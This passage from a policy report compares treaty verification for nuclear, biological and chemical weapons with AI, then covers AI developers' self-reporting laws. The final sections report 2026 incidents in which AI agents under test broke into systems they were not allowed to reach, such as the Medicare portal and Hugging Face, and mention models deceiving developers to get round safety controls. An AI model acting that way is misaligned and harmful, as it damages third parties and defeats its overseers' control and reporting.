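A state with a Protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, research that involves no nuclear material, and ordinary buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, and can ask for access within two hours when they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. A state that says it can't provide such access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency at a nearby location or by other means. That clause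 protects private property and military secrets, but a violator could use it to delay inspectors.

The longer list makes it harder to lie consistently. A secret enrichment plant needs ore and centrifuges, so a government that hides the plant must also falsify its declarations about mines and factories.

Even so, most inspections still check whether declarations are correct. In 2014 the IAEA carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks, but only 78 visits under the extra access rights. The search for undeclared material is also slow. Of the 137 states that had both kinds of agreement in force in 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. For 61 others it could vouch only for the declared material. This narrower conclusion doesn't imply suspicion, because the agency often takes years to finish an evaluation.

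It is hard to establish whether stronger checking made states more honest. South Korea is the best evidence that it did. Its Protocol gave inspectors new rights to visit its laboratories, and the country admitted its experiments within months of the Protocol coming into force. But the government was not running a weapons programme at the time, so it had little to lose by confessing.

Joining the Protocol is voluntary, so a state with a great deal to hide can decline to sign. Syria had no Protocol while it was building its suspected reactor. Iran began applying one provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, in response to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024*. While Iran was applying the Protocol, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.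 Baker knows of no other state that pursued a nuclear weapon while under a Protocol. The Protocol may have deterred some states, but honest states were also more likely to accept it, and the record is not enough to separate the two effects.

### The programmes that are missing

The table includes only programmes that somebody found or that the state revealed. Any programme that is still secret would be missing, which makes detection look better than it is. Leaving out such programmes also lowers the average gap, which is more than ten years, because their gaps are still growing.

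Baker gives reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. States want the bomb partly for deterrence and prestige, and a secret bomb provides little of either. New governments also tend to reveal what their predecessors did. But of the ten states known to have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. The argument is also weaker for programmes that never produced a bomb, since a government that quietly gave up its programme has no reason to mention it.

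Most states had nothing to hide. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT, equivalent to about 4% of the 182 states that had comprehensive agreements in 2024. An agency that accepted every declaration without inspecting anything would have been right about the other 96%. Thousands of clean inspections are therefore weak evidence of how the system would cope with a determined violator, and the relevant evidence comes from a handful of cases. This also limits Baker's finding that the strongest widely used system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. Baker acknowledges that hardly any state has tested the Additional Protocol.

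### Iran in late 2026

Inspectors can quickly lose track of material they have already verified, as happened in Iran in 2025. Before June of that year they were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and then withdrew its staff for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. This sequence comes from the agency's November 2026 report, as printed in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

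Some inspections resumed. In September 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures, and the IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had returned to almost all the facilities that the attacks had not hit. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the same day the board passed another resolution on the country's nuclear programme. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

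The largest unknown is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, not far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. The IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms in June 2025 and has not been able to verify its size, condition or location since. It has also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, so the 60% stock alone amounts to about ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of even one within a month, a goal it repeated to Iran in a letter of July 2025, but by the November 2026 report it had been unable to check for 17 months.

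Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit it the following day, when the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is, though diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel complex in the city. Satellites have photographed vehicles moving near the tunnels, but the images cannot show whether there is uranium inside.

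None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. The agency has said only that it cannot rule out diversion, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly warns against treating a failure to verify as evidence of a bomb. In October Grossi saw no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran says it does not want a weapon.

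Iran's stated reason for keeping inspectors out is the fear of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, a sympathetic Iranian account, reports the government's argument that the United States sees the inspectors' information and could use it to choose targets. Iran also complained about an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and Grossi promised in reply to protect confidential data. Other states had bombed Iran's declared sites, and no assurance from the agency can rule out a repeat, though the argument is also convenient for a government with something to hide. By late November Iran was still refusing access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's other conditions.

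### What carries over to AI

In 2023, before these wars, Baker was cautiously optimistic about AI treaties, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying them would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators had managed. States had told each other where their missile bases were, so they might also disclose their data centres. Inspectors had worked near secret centrifuge designs without learning them, and might be able to do the same with chip designs. The conclusion applies only to large-scale training on specialised chips, checked through mechanisms built into the chips. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

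It also depends on two preparations that Baker calls tall orders. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data and software. Governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete inspection system whose powers they could expand quickly. The second recommendation comes directly from the nuclear record, since the original safeguards agreements were so hard to amend that each state had to accept the Additional Protocol separately. Iraq's programme had created the political will to close the gap, but adopting the protocol still took years, and some countries never accepted it.

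AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, while uranium comes from many places. But several properties that make nuclear inspection work have no counterpart in AI. Diverting plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Chips also don't shed particles that an inspector could swab to detect a past training run.

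The many lawful uses of chips cause a different problem. States generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant, so Baker treats the discovery of one as strong evidence of a violation. A company may have lawful reasons to keep a data centre secret, such as protecting a customer or a product launch. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than identifying a substance. They also point out that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant updating, and that qualified inspectors can earn several times as much in industry.

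Making the material for a bomb also took so long that a late discovery could still be useful. The nuclear system missed secret programmes for years, but all of them came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. The shortest gap in the table is about two years, whereas Brockway would finish its forbidden training run in under six months.

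## Biological and chemical weapons: declarations with and without inspection

Nuclear inspectors have always had a declaration to check, even when it was incomplete. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors and relies on a voluntary exchange of information. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has compulsory declarations and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both treaties deal with large dual-use industries, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what inspection adds to self-reporting.

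| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Reports by states | A yearly exchange, which members are urged to join | Compulsory declarations of weapons, former weapons factories and many civilian plants |
| Routine inspection | None | Weapons stores, destruction sites and industry |
| Inspection of a suspected site | None | On challenge by another member, with no right of refusal |
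| Permanent body | A support unit with three full-time staff | The OPCW, with its own inspectors |

The BWC bans items according to their purpose. A state may hold a germ, a toxin or a fermenter only for a peaceful purpose, and the kind and quantity must fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the "general purpose criterion" and notes that it still works whatever scientists discover. Unlike a compute threshold, it doesn't become outdated, but it requires someone to judge what a laboratory is for. The CWC uses the same criterion and adds lists of chemicals with set quantities that its inspectors can check.

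### Biopreparat and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and set up a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, the following year. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the most serious breach in the treaty's history. The programme ran until 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, though estimates vary with how many army laboratories they include. Its staff produced and stored large amounts of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles. Outsiders knew Biopreparat as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, and some of its plants did make them.

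In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax occurs in livestock in that region, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty but had no right to send inspectors. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. In the early 1990s, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

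Defectors revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. After hearing Pasechnik's account, Britain and the United States complained privately to the Soviet Union. The treaty's remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

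American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied doing any offensive work and restricted what the visitors could see. A Soviet team that included Alibek visited American sites in December. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk accident, which happened while he was Communist Party chief there. He also acknowledged that the offensive programme had continued in breach of the treaty, and ordered an end to it.

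In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, first to civilian sites and then to military ones. Western teams saw several Russian institutes, and Russian teams went to pharmaceutical plants in the West. But the governments could not agree on terms for military laboratories, and the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s. By then, Western experts had still not entered the military laboratory at Sverdlovsk. Because the visits were reciprocal, each side had to be willing to grant whatever access it asked for, and Western drug companies had secrets of their own. Even after Russia's leadership had admitted to the programme, outsiders could not confirm that it had stopped.

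### Why so many people kept quiet

Biopreparat stayed hidden for 16 years, until Pasechnik defected. Even if only one in ten of its 50,000 employees understood what the work was for, about 5,000 people kept the secret.

Many of the others probably had little to reveal. Managers divided the work into small parts, so a technician who grew bacteria could believe they were for a vaccine. Those who knew more had heard that the Americans were running a similar programme. Alibek later said he believed this until he saw the abandoned American facilities in 1991. The jobs were also well paid by Soviet standards, and anyone who talked risked prosecution for treason. Foreign travel was rare, and Pasechnik defected during a work trip to France.

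Insiders also had nobody suitable to tell. The BWC had no organisation that could receive a report, the Soviet press was censored and the courts were no help, so an insider who wanted to stop the programme had to reach a foreign government. It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered, because most of what is known comes from people who eventually left, and their accounts may not describe colleagues who stayed because they thought the work was right.

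### A yearly exchange without checks

BWC members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and began in 1987, while Biopreparat was still running. According to a UN briefing of August 2025, the aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". States report on their research centres, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories, among other things. One form, listed in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, covers past offensive programmes. Russia used it in 1992 to admit to having had one, but the American and British governments considered the account incomplete.

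Successive conferences have urged or called upon states to submit the reports, according to the UN briefing, so Wasil and colleagues go too far in describing them as required. Participation has still improved. CBW Events (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023, the first year with more than 100, and 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the 187 members. Members can keep their reports from the public, and no official body checks them. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists low participation, a lack of analysis, and doubts about accuracy and completeness among the system's weaknesses.

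Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added binding checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, it objected that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", in the US ambassador's words, and that inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets. On this view, the protocol fits Coe and Vaynman's case of a deal with no acceptable level of openness, because inspections could miss violations and still expose too much. It is less clear whether the United States would have accepted a better protocol, since a government that dislikes a treaty can use either objection.

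Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), and it met again in February and August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, by the end of August. That figure overstates their progress, because states can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if they don't accept the whole document.

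The members agree that the 2027 Review Conference should create another working group on verification. They have argued over whether that group may consider "possible legally-binding measures" and whether verification should cover the whole treaty. The United States proposed concentrating on the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Iran and Russia have objected to the general direction of the report, but the vast majority of delegations broadly support it. Export controls are probably the hardest issue. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the dispute as one between easier access to materials for peaceful work and each state's right to block risky transfers.

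The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the group succeeds, the convention will still have no inspectors, more than fifty years after it came into force.

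### Inspecting a chemical plant

The CWC sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Sarin, a nerve agent, is on the strictest list. Thiodiglycol is on the middle list because it is used in some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. A plant that makes or uses more than a tonne of it a year must declare this, and inspectors may visit if the amount exceeds ten tonnes. The last list includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics.

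Inspectors compare a plant's records with what the state declared, walk through the site, and look for equipment that isn't needed to make the declared product. The proposed OPCW budget for 2027 would pay for 241 industry inspections, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so the average plant would be inspected about once every twenty years, though inspectors visit the more dangerous ones more often.

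Suppose inspectors suspect that a pesticide factory is making an ingredient of sarin. Under managed access, the owner may lock away documents, cover control panels, log off computers and admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. If there are many similar buildings, the inspectors may have to choose some at random to inspect. They can test a sample with an instrument that compares it with a library of banned chemicals and their ingredients and shows only whether there is a match, so the pesticide's recipe stays secret. If the owner refuses to open a room, the state has to offer some other way of settling the question, such as a sample of the room's waste.

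War on the Rocks calls this property filterability. Chemists can achieve it because they are mostly looking for known molecules. Inspectors have no such test for whether a training run used a forbidden method.

The treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state can still use managed access, and may take up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let it into the site, although inspectors watch what leaves in the meantime.

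Wasil and colleagues credit this power with a crucial role in making the treaty effective, but they don't cite a case, and no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that an inspection that finds nothing would clear the accused state's name. A request also reveals what the accuser's spies know and invites a challenge in return. Members have also had milder options. After the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples on British soil rather than demand entry to Russian laboratories. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but that would be difficult to prove, and each year without a challenge probably makes the first request look more hostile.

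### What the OPCW achieved and what it missed

Inspectors have overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared when they joined, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents in all. The United States destroyed the last of its own in 2023. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to confirm that a state has destroyed its stockpile.

The failures were again omissions from declarations. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. OPCW inspectors were overseeing its destruction when the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began in 2011. After he fell, the new government reported a further stock that his government had kept back, including several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent.

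Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the declaration was incomplete. Foreign governments helped to remove and destroy the declared chemicals, yet the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. In 2021 the organisation's members suspended some of Syria's rights.

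The inspectors had realised early on that Syria's declaration was unreliable. They have recorded 26 issues with it since 2014, of which 19 were still open in 2026, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. These issues concerned chemicals and munitions that Syria had not declared or that nobody could verify. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria had listed 26 locations with chemical weapons, but the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more. Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons, and the inspectors could not force it to account for what was missing.

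Inspectors made little further progress until that government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited them in, and the OPCW has been in the country continuously since November 2025. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Karabacak's *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (2026) reports that Syria put the number at 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, similar to ones used in attacks in 2013 and 2017, and detained 18 people. The searches also turned up ingredients for sarin and thousands of pages of documents. AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reports that the OPCW's director general, Fernando Arias, said the finds confirmed that Assad's government had concealed the extent of its programme.

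Syria amended its declaration three times in June, adding another production facility. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, Defence24 notes, and the OPCW still did not consider the original declaration accurate and complete. Members had restored Syria's rights by October, and the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the step. On 24 November Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the country's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). As in South Africa, the search for what was missing began to produce results once the government wanted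 it to succeed.

Russia may be hiding more than either country did. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Britain accuses Russian agents of using Novichok, a nerve agent, in Salisbury six months later and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both accusations. If Britain is right, Russia still had a smaller, undeclared capability after inspectors confirmed that the declared stockpile was gone.

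### Comparing more than two treaties

Wasil and colleagues also looked at the IAEA, the START treaties on nuclear missiles and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls. The START inspections worked until Russia halted them in 2022 and then suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both promised to respect the limits on warheads, but neither could check on the other as before. Wassenaar has no inspectors and decides by consensus, so Russia has been able to obstruct updates to the list of controlled goods, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it.

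They conclude that verification is essential, but their cases can't show that inspection reduces cheating, because there are only five agreements and states broke or obstructed all of them, including the three with inspectors. The cases do show that an inspection system can fail for reasons unrelated to what it inspects, and that both the IAEA and the OPCW depend on a Security Council where a member may protect the violator.

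Two larger comparisons came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, where about 60 participants worked with the university's treaty database. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups: those with independent verification, unchecked self-reports, only consultation, or no oversight. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

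These numbers describe what governments were willing to sign. The study did not examine whether governments complied better with the verified agreements. Its categories are also loose: independent verification is supposed to mean that a separate body has access, but the examples include the SALT agreements of the 1970s, under which the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other by satellite, without on-site inspections.

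The other study, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access have the most weight, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover, then the independence of the inspectors and the use of satellites. START I scored highest, at 58.69, and the BWC scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. The team attributes the exceptions to politics: Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the means to demand strict checks from the other, while agreements among many states tend to be weaker.

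The team chose the weights, though readers can change them in its online tool, and reporting scores to two decimal places suggests more precision than a two-day exercise can deliver. The Antarctic Treaty's score of 17.35 looks wrong because it is slightly below the score for the BWC, which has no inspections, even though the Antarctic Treaty lets its consultative members inspect any station at any time. The article gives no score for the CWC, so readers cannot use it to compare chemical and biological weapons.

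### What inspection explains, and what else might

Inspection clearly helped with weapons that governments were willing to declare, because other states could see them destroyed. As in the nuclear cases, compulsory declarations also gave inspectors something to question. From 2014 the OPCW could list what Syria had failed to explain, whereas in the 1980s Moscow had submitted no inventory that could be checked. But neither treaty exposed the full extent of a hidden programme while the government was determined to keep it secret. It took defectors to do that in the Soviet case, and a change of government in Libya and Syria.

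Governments' motives may explain part of the contrast. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, before the CWC existed, so some of the destruction credited to inspection would probably have happened anyway. States may accept inspectors mainly for weapons they are ready to give up. Moscow was also still resisting inspections on its territory when the BWC was negotiated, but had dropped much of that resistance by the time of the CWC.

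Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. A militarily useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes, while a laboratory can regrow a biological one from a small vial. Inspectors with all the OPCW's powers might have missed much of Biopreparat, although Soviet officials would have struggled to explain a factory able to fill missiles with anthrax.

The number of known violations doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it is bound to be higher for the treaty with inspectors. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons. That may be right, or most armies may simply not have wanted weapons that were so unpredictable.

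An inspectorate like the OPCW could confirm that a country had shut down its declared AI chip clusters, but a hidden copy of a model's weights would be as hard to find as a vial of anthrax.

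## What AI developers and laboratories report about themselves

AI companies also file declarations, but no inspectorate like the OPCW checks them. California and the European Union already require such reports, and New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027. None of these laws caps development, but they show what a frontier developer's self-report looks like, and the companies' behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence of how reliable these reports are.

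### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are aimed at the same companies. California and New York define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). All three laws give extra duties to "large" developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by pausing a training run and resuming it later as fine-tuning. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

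| Law | Trigger | Content | Deadline for incidents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million | Safety framework, report on each new model, quarterly summary of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, plus registration | 72 hours, or 24 hours | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
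| SB 315, from January 2027 | A compute threshold; more duties above $500 million | Registration and model reports; framework and outside audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act, for new models since August 2025 | Presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of passing the threshold, technical documents, risk assessments | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where needed, national authorities |

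Companies send the 24-hour warnings to whichever authority can act on the danger, such as the police, and publish their frameworks and model reports on their websites.

A framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it would respond. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists ten subjects that California's version must cover, including the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of internal use. The model report, due by the day of release, gives the intended uses and, for large developers, the results of the risk assessments. For a limit like Amodei's waiting period, the quarterly summary is the most useful document because it covers models that outsiders cannot access.

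Incident reports are short. New York asks for the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

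In Europe, a developer has two weeks to tell the Commission that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Other American states are considering laws closer to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites a Michigan bill among others.

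None of the three state laws requires an inventory of chips, data centres and training runs. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant's accounting records with the material it holds, but a Californian official has to rely mostly on written descriptions.

### What the laws leave to the developer

The developer decides how dangerous a model has to be before special precautions apply, which tests would reveal the danger, and whether its precautions are adequate. The law then holds the developer to what it wrote, which gives the developer a reason to write vaguely.

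The first publicised allegation that a company had breached SB 53 was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

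Developers also decide which events are serious enough to report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists three kinds of "critical safety incident": harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or property damage. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) lists a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's safety controls.

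SB 53, California's AI safety law, sets a high threshold for reporting. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing or running code.) California said that the attack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

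The deadline also depends on the developer, since the countdown starts only when it learns of the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the company concludes that an incident happened, or knows facts that make it reasonable to believe one did, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The second condition stops a company from delaying the report by refusing to reach a conclusion, but it doesn't affect a company that isn't looking for incidents.

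New York also lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from their published reports. Developers must justify the cuts and keep records, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but its description fits what happened in 2026.

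### Scores for promises kept

AI companies made voluntary commitments before they had legal duties. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight of these commitments, made from 2023 onwards, using a detailed rubric that gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

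A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company protects its weights. The company may still have good security that it hasn't disclosed, and a company that publishes a good policy may not follow it.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a team led by Stanford researchers, has the same limitation. It scores companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their data, computation, models and users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the team had also changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training computation was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Outsiders mostly have to estimate this figure, which a compute threshold depends on.

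The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. The grades reflect the panel's views on what a responsible company should do, as well as whether a company keeps its commitments.

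These scores are useful for spotting what companies don't disclose, but they can't show whether the disclosures are true. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on that question.

### How long outsiders waited in 2026

At several companies, agents under test or in training reached computer systems that belonged to somebody else. The table gives the published dates for 2026.

| Incident | Event | Company knew | Victim or authority told | Made public | First to disclose |
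|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: German wiki site | Spring | Before the press report | Unknown | Early September | Reuters |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | By 24 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: unauthorised use of an access key | By 25 May | 25 May | Unknown | 16 September | OpenAI |
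| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | After Hugging Face told it | The victim found out itself | 16 July; OpenAI's account 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | Unknown | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Meta: details unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Months after the event | Meta |

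The evidence for some rows is thin. Only bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, dates the Google incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months late, but it doesn't establish that Meta's agents reached anyone else's systems. The April date for Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

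The Medicare case has the fullest timeline. On 18 June (already the 19th in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to notice the incident and at least 29 more to tell the government.

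#### Not knowing

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only when it reviewed what Information Age describes as "billions" of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against the company in November, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Even the strictest reporting rule would not have produced prompt reports, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

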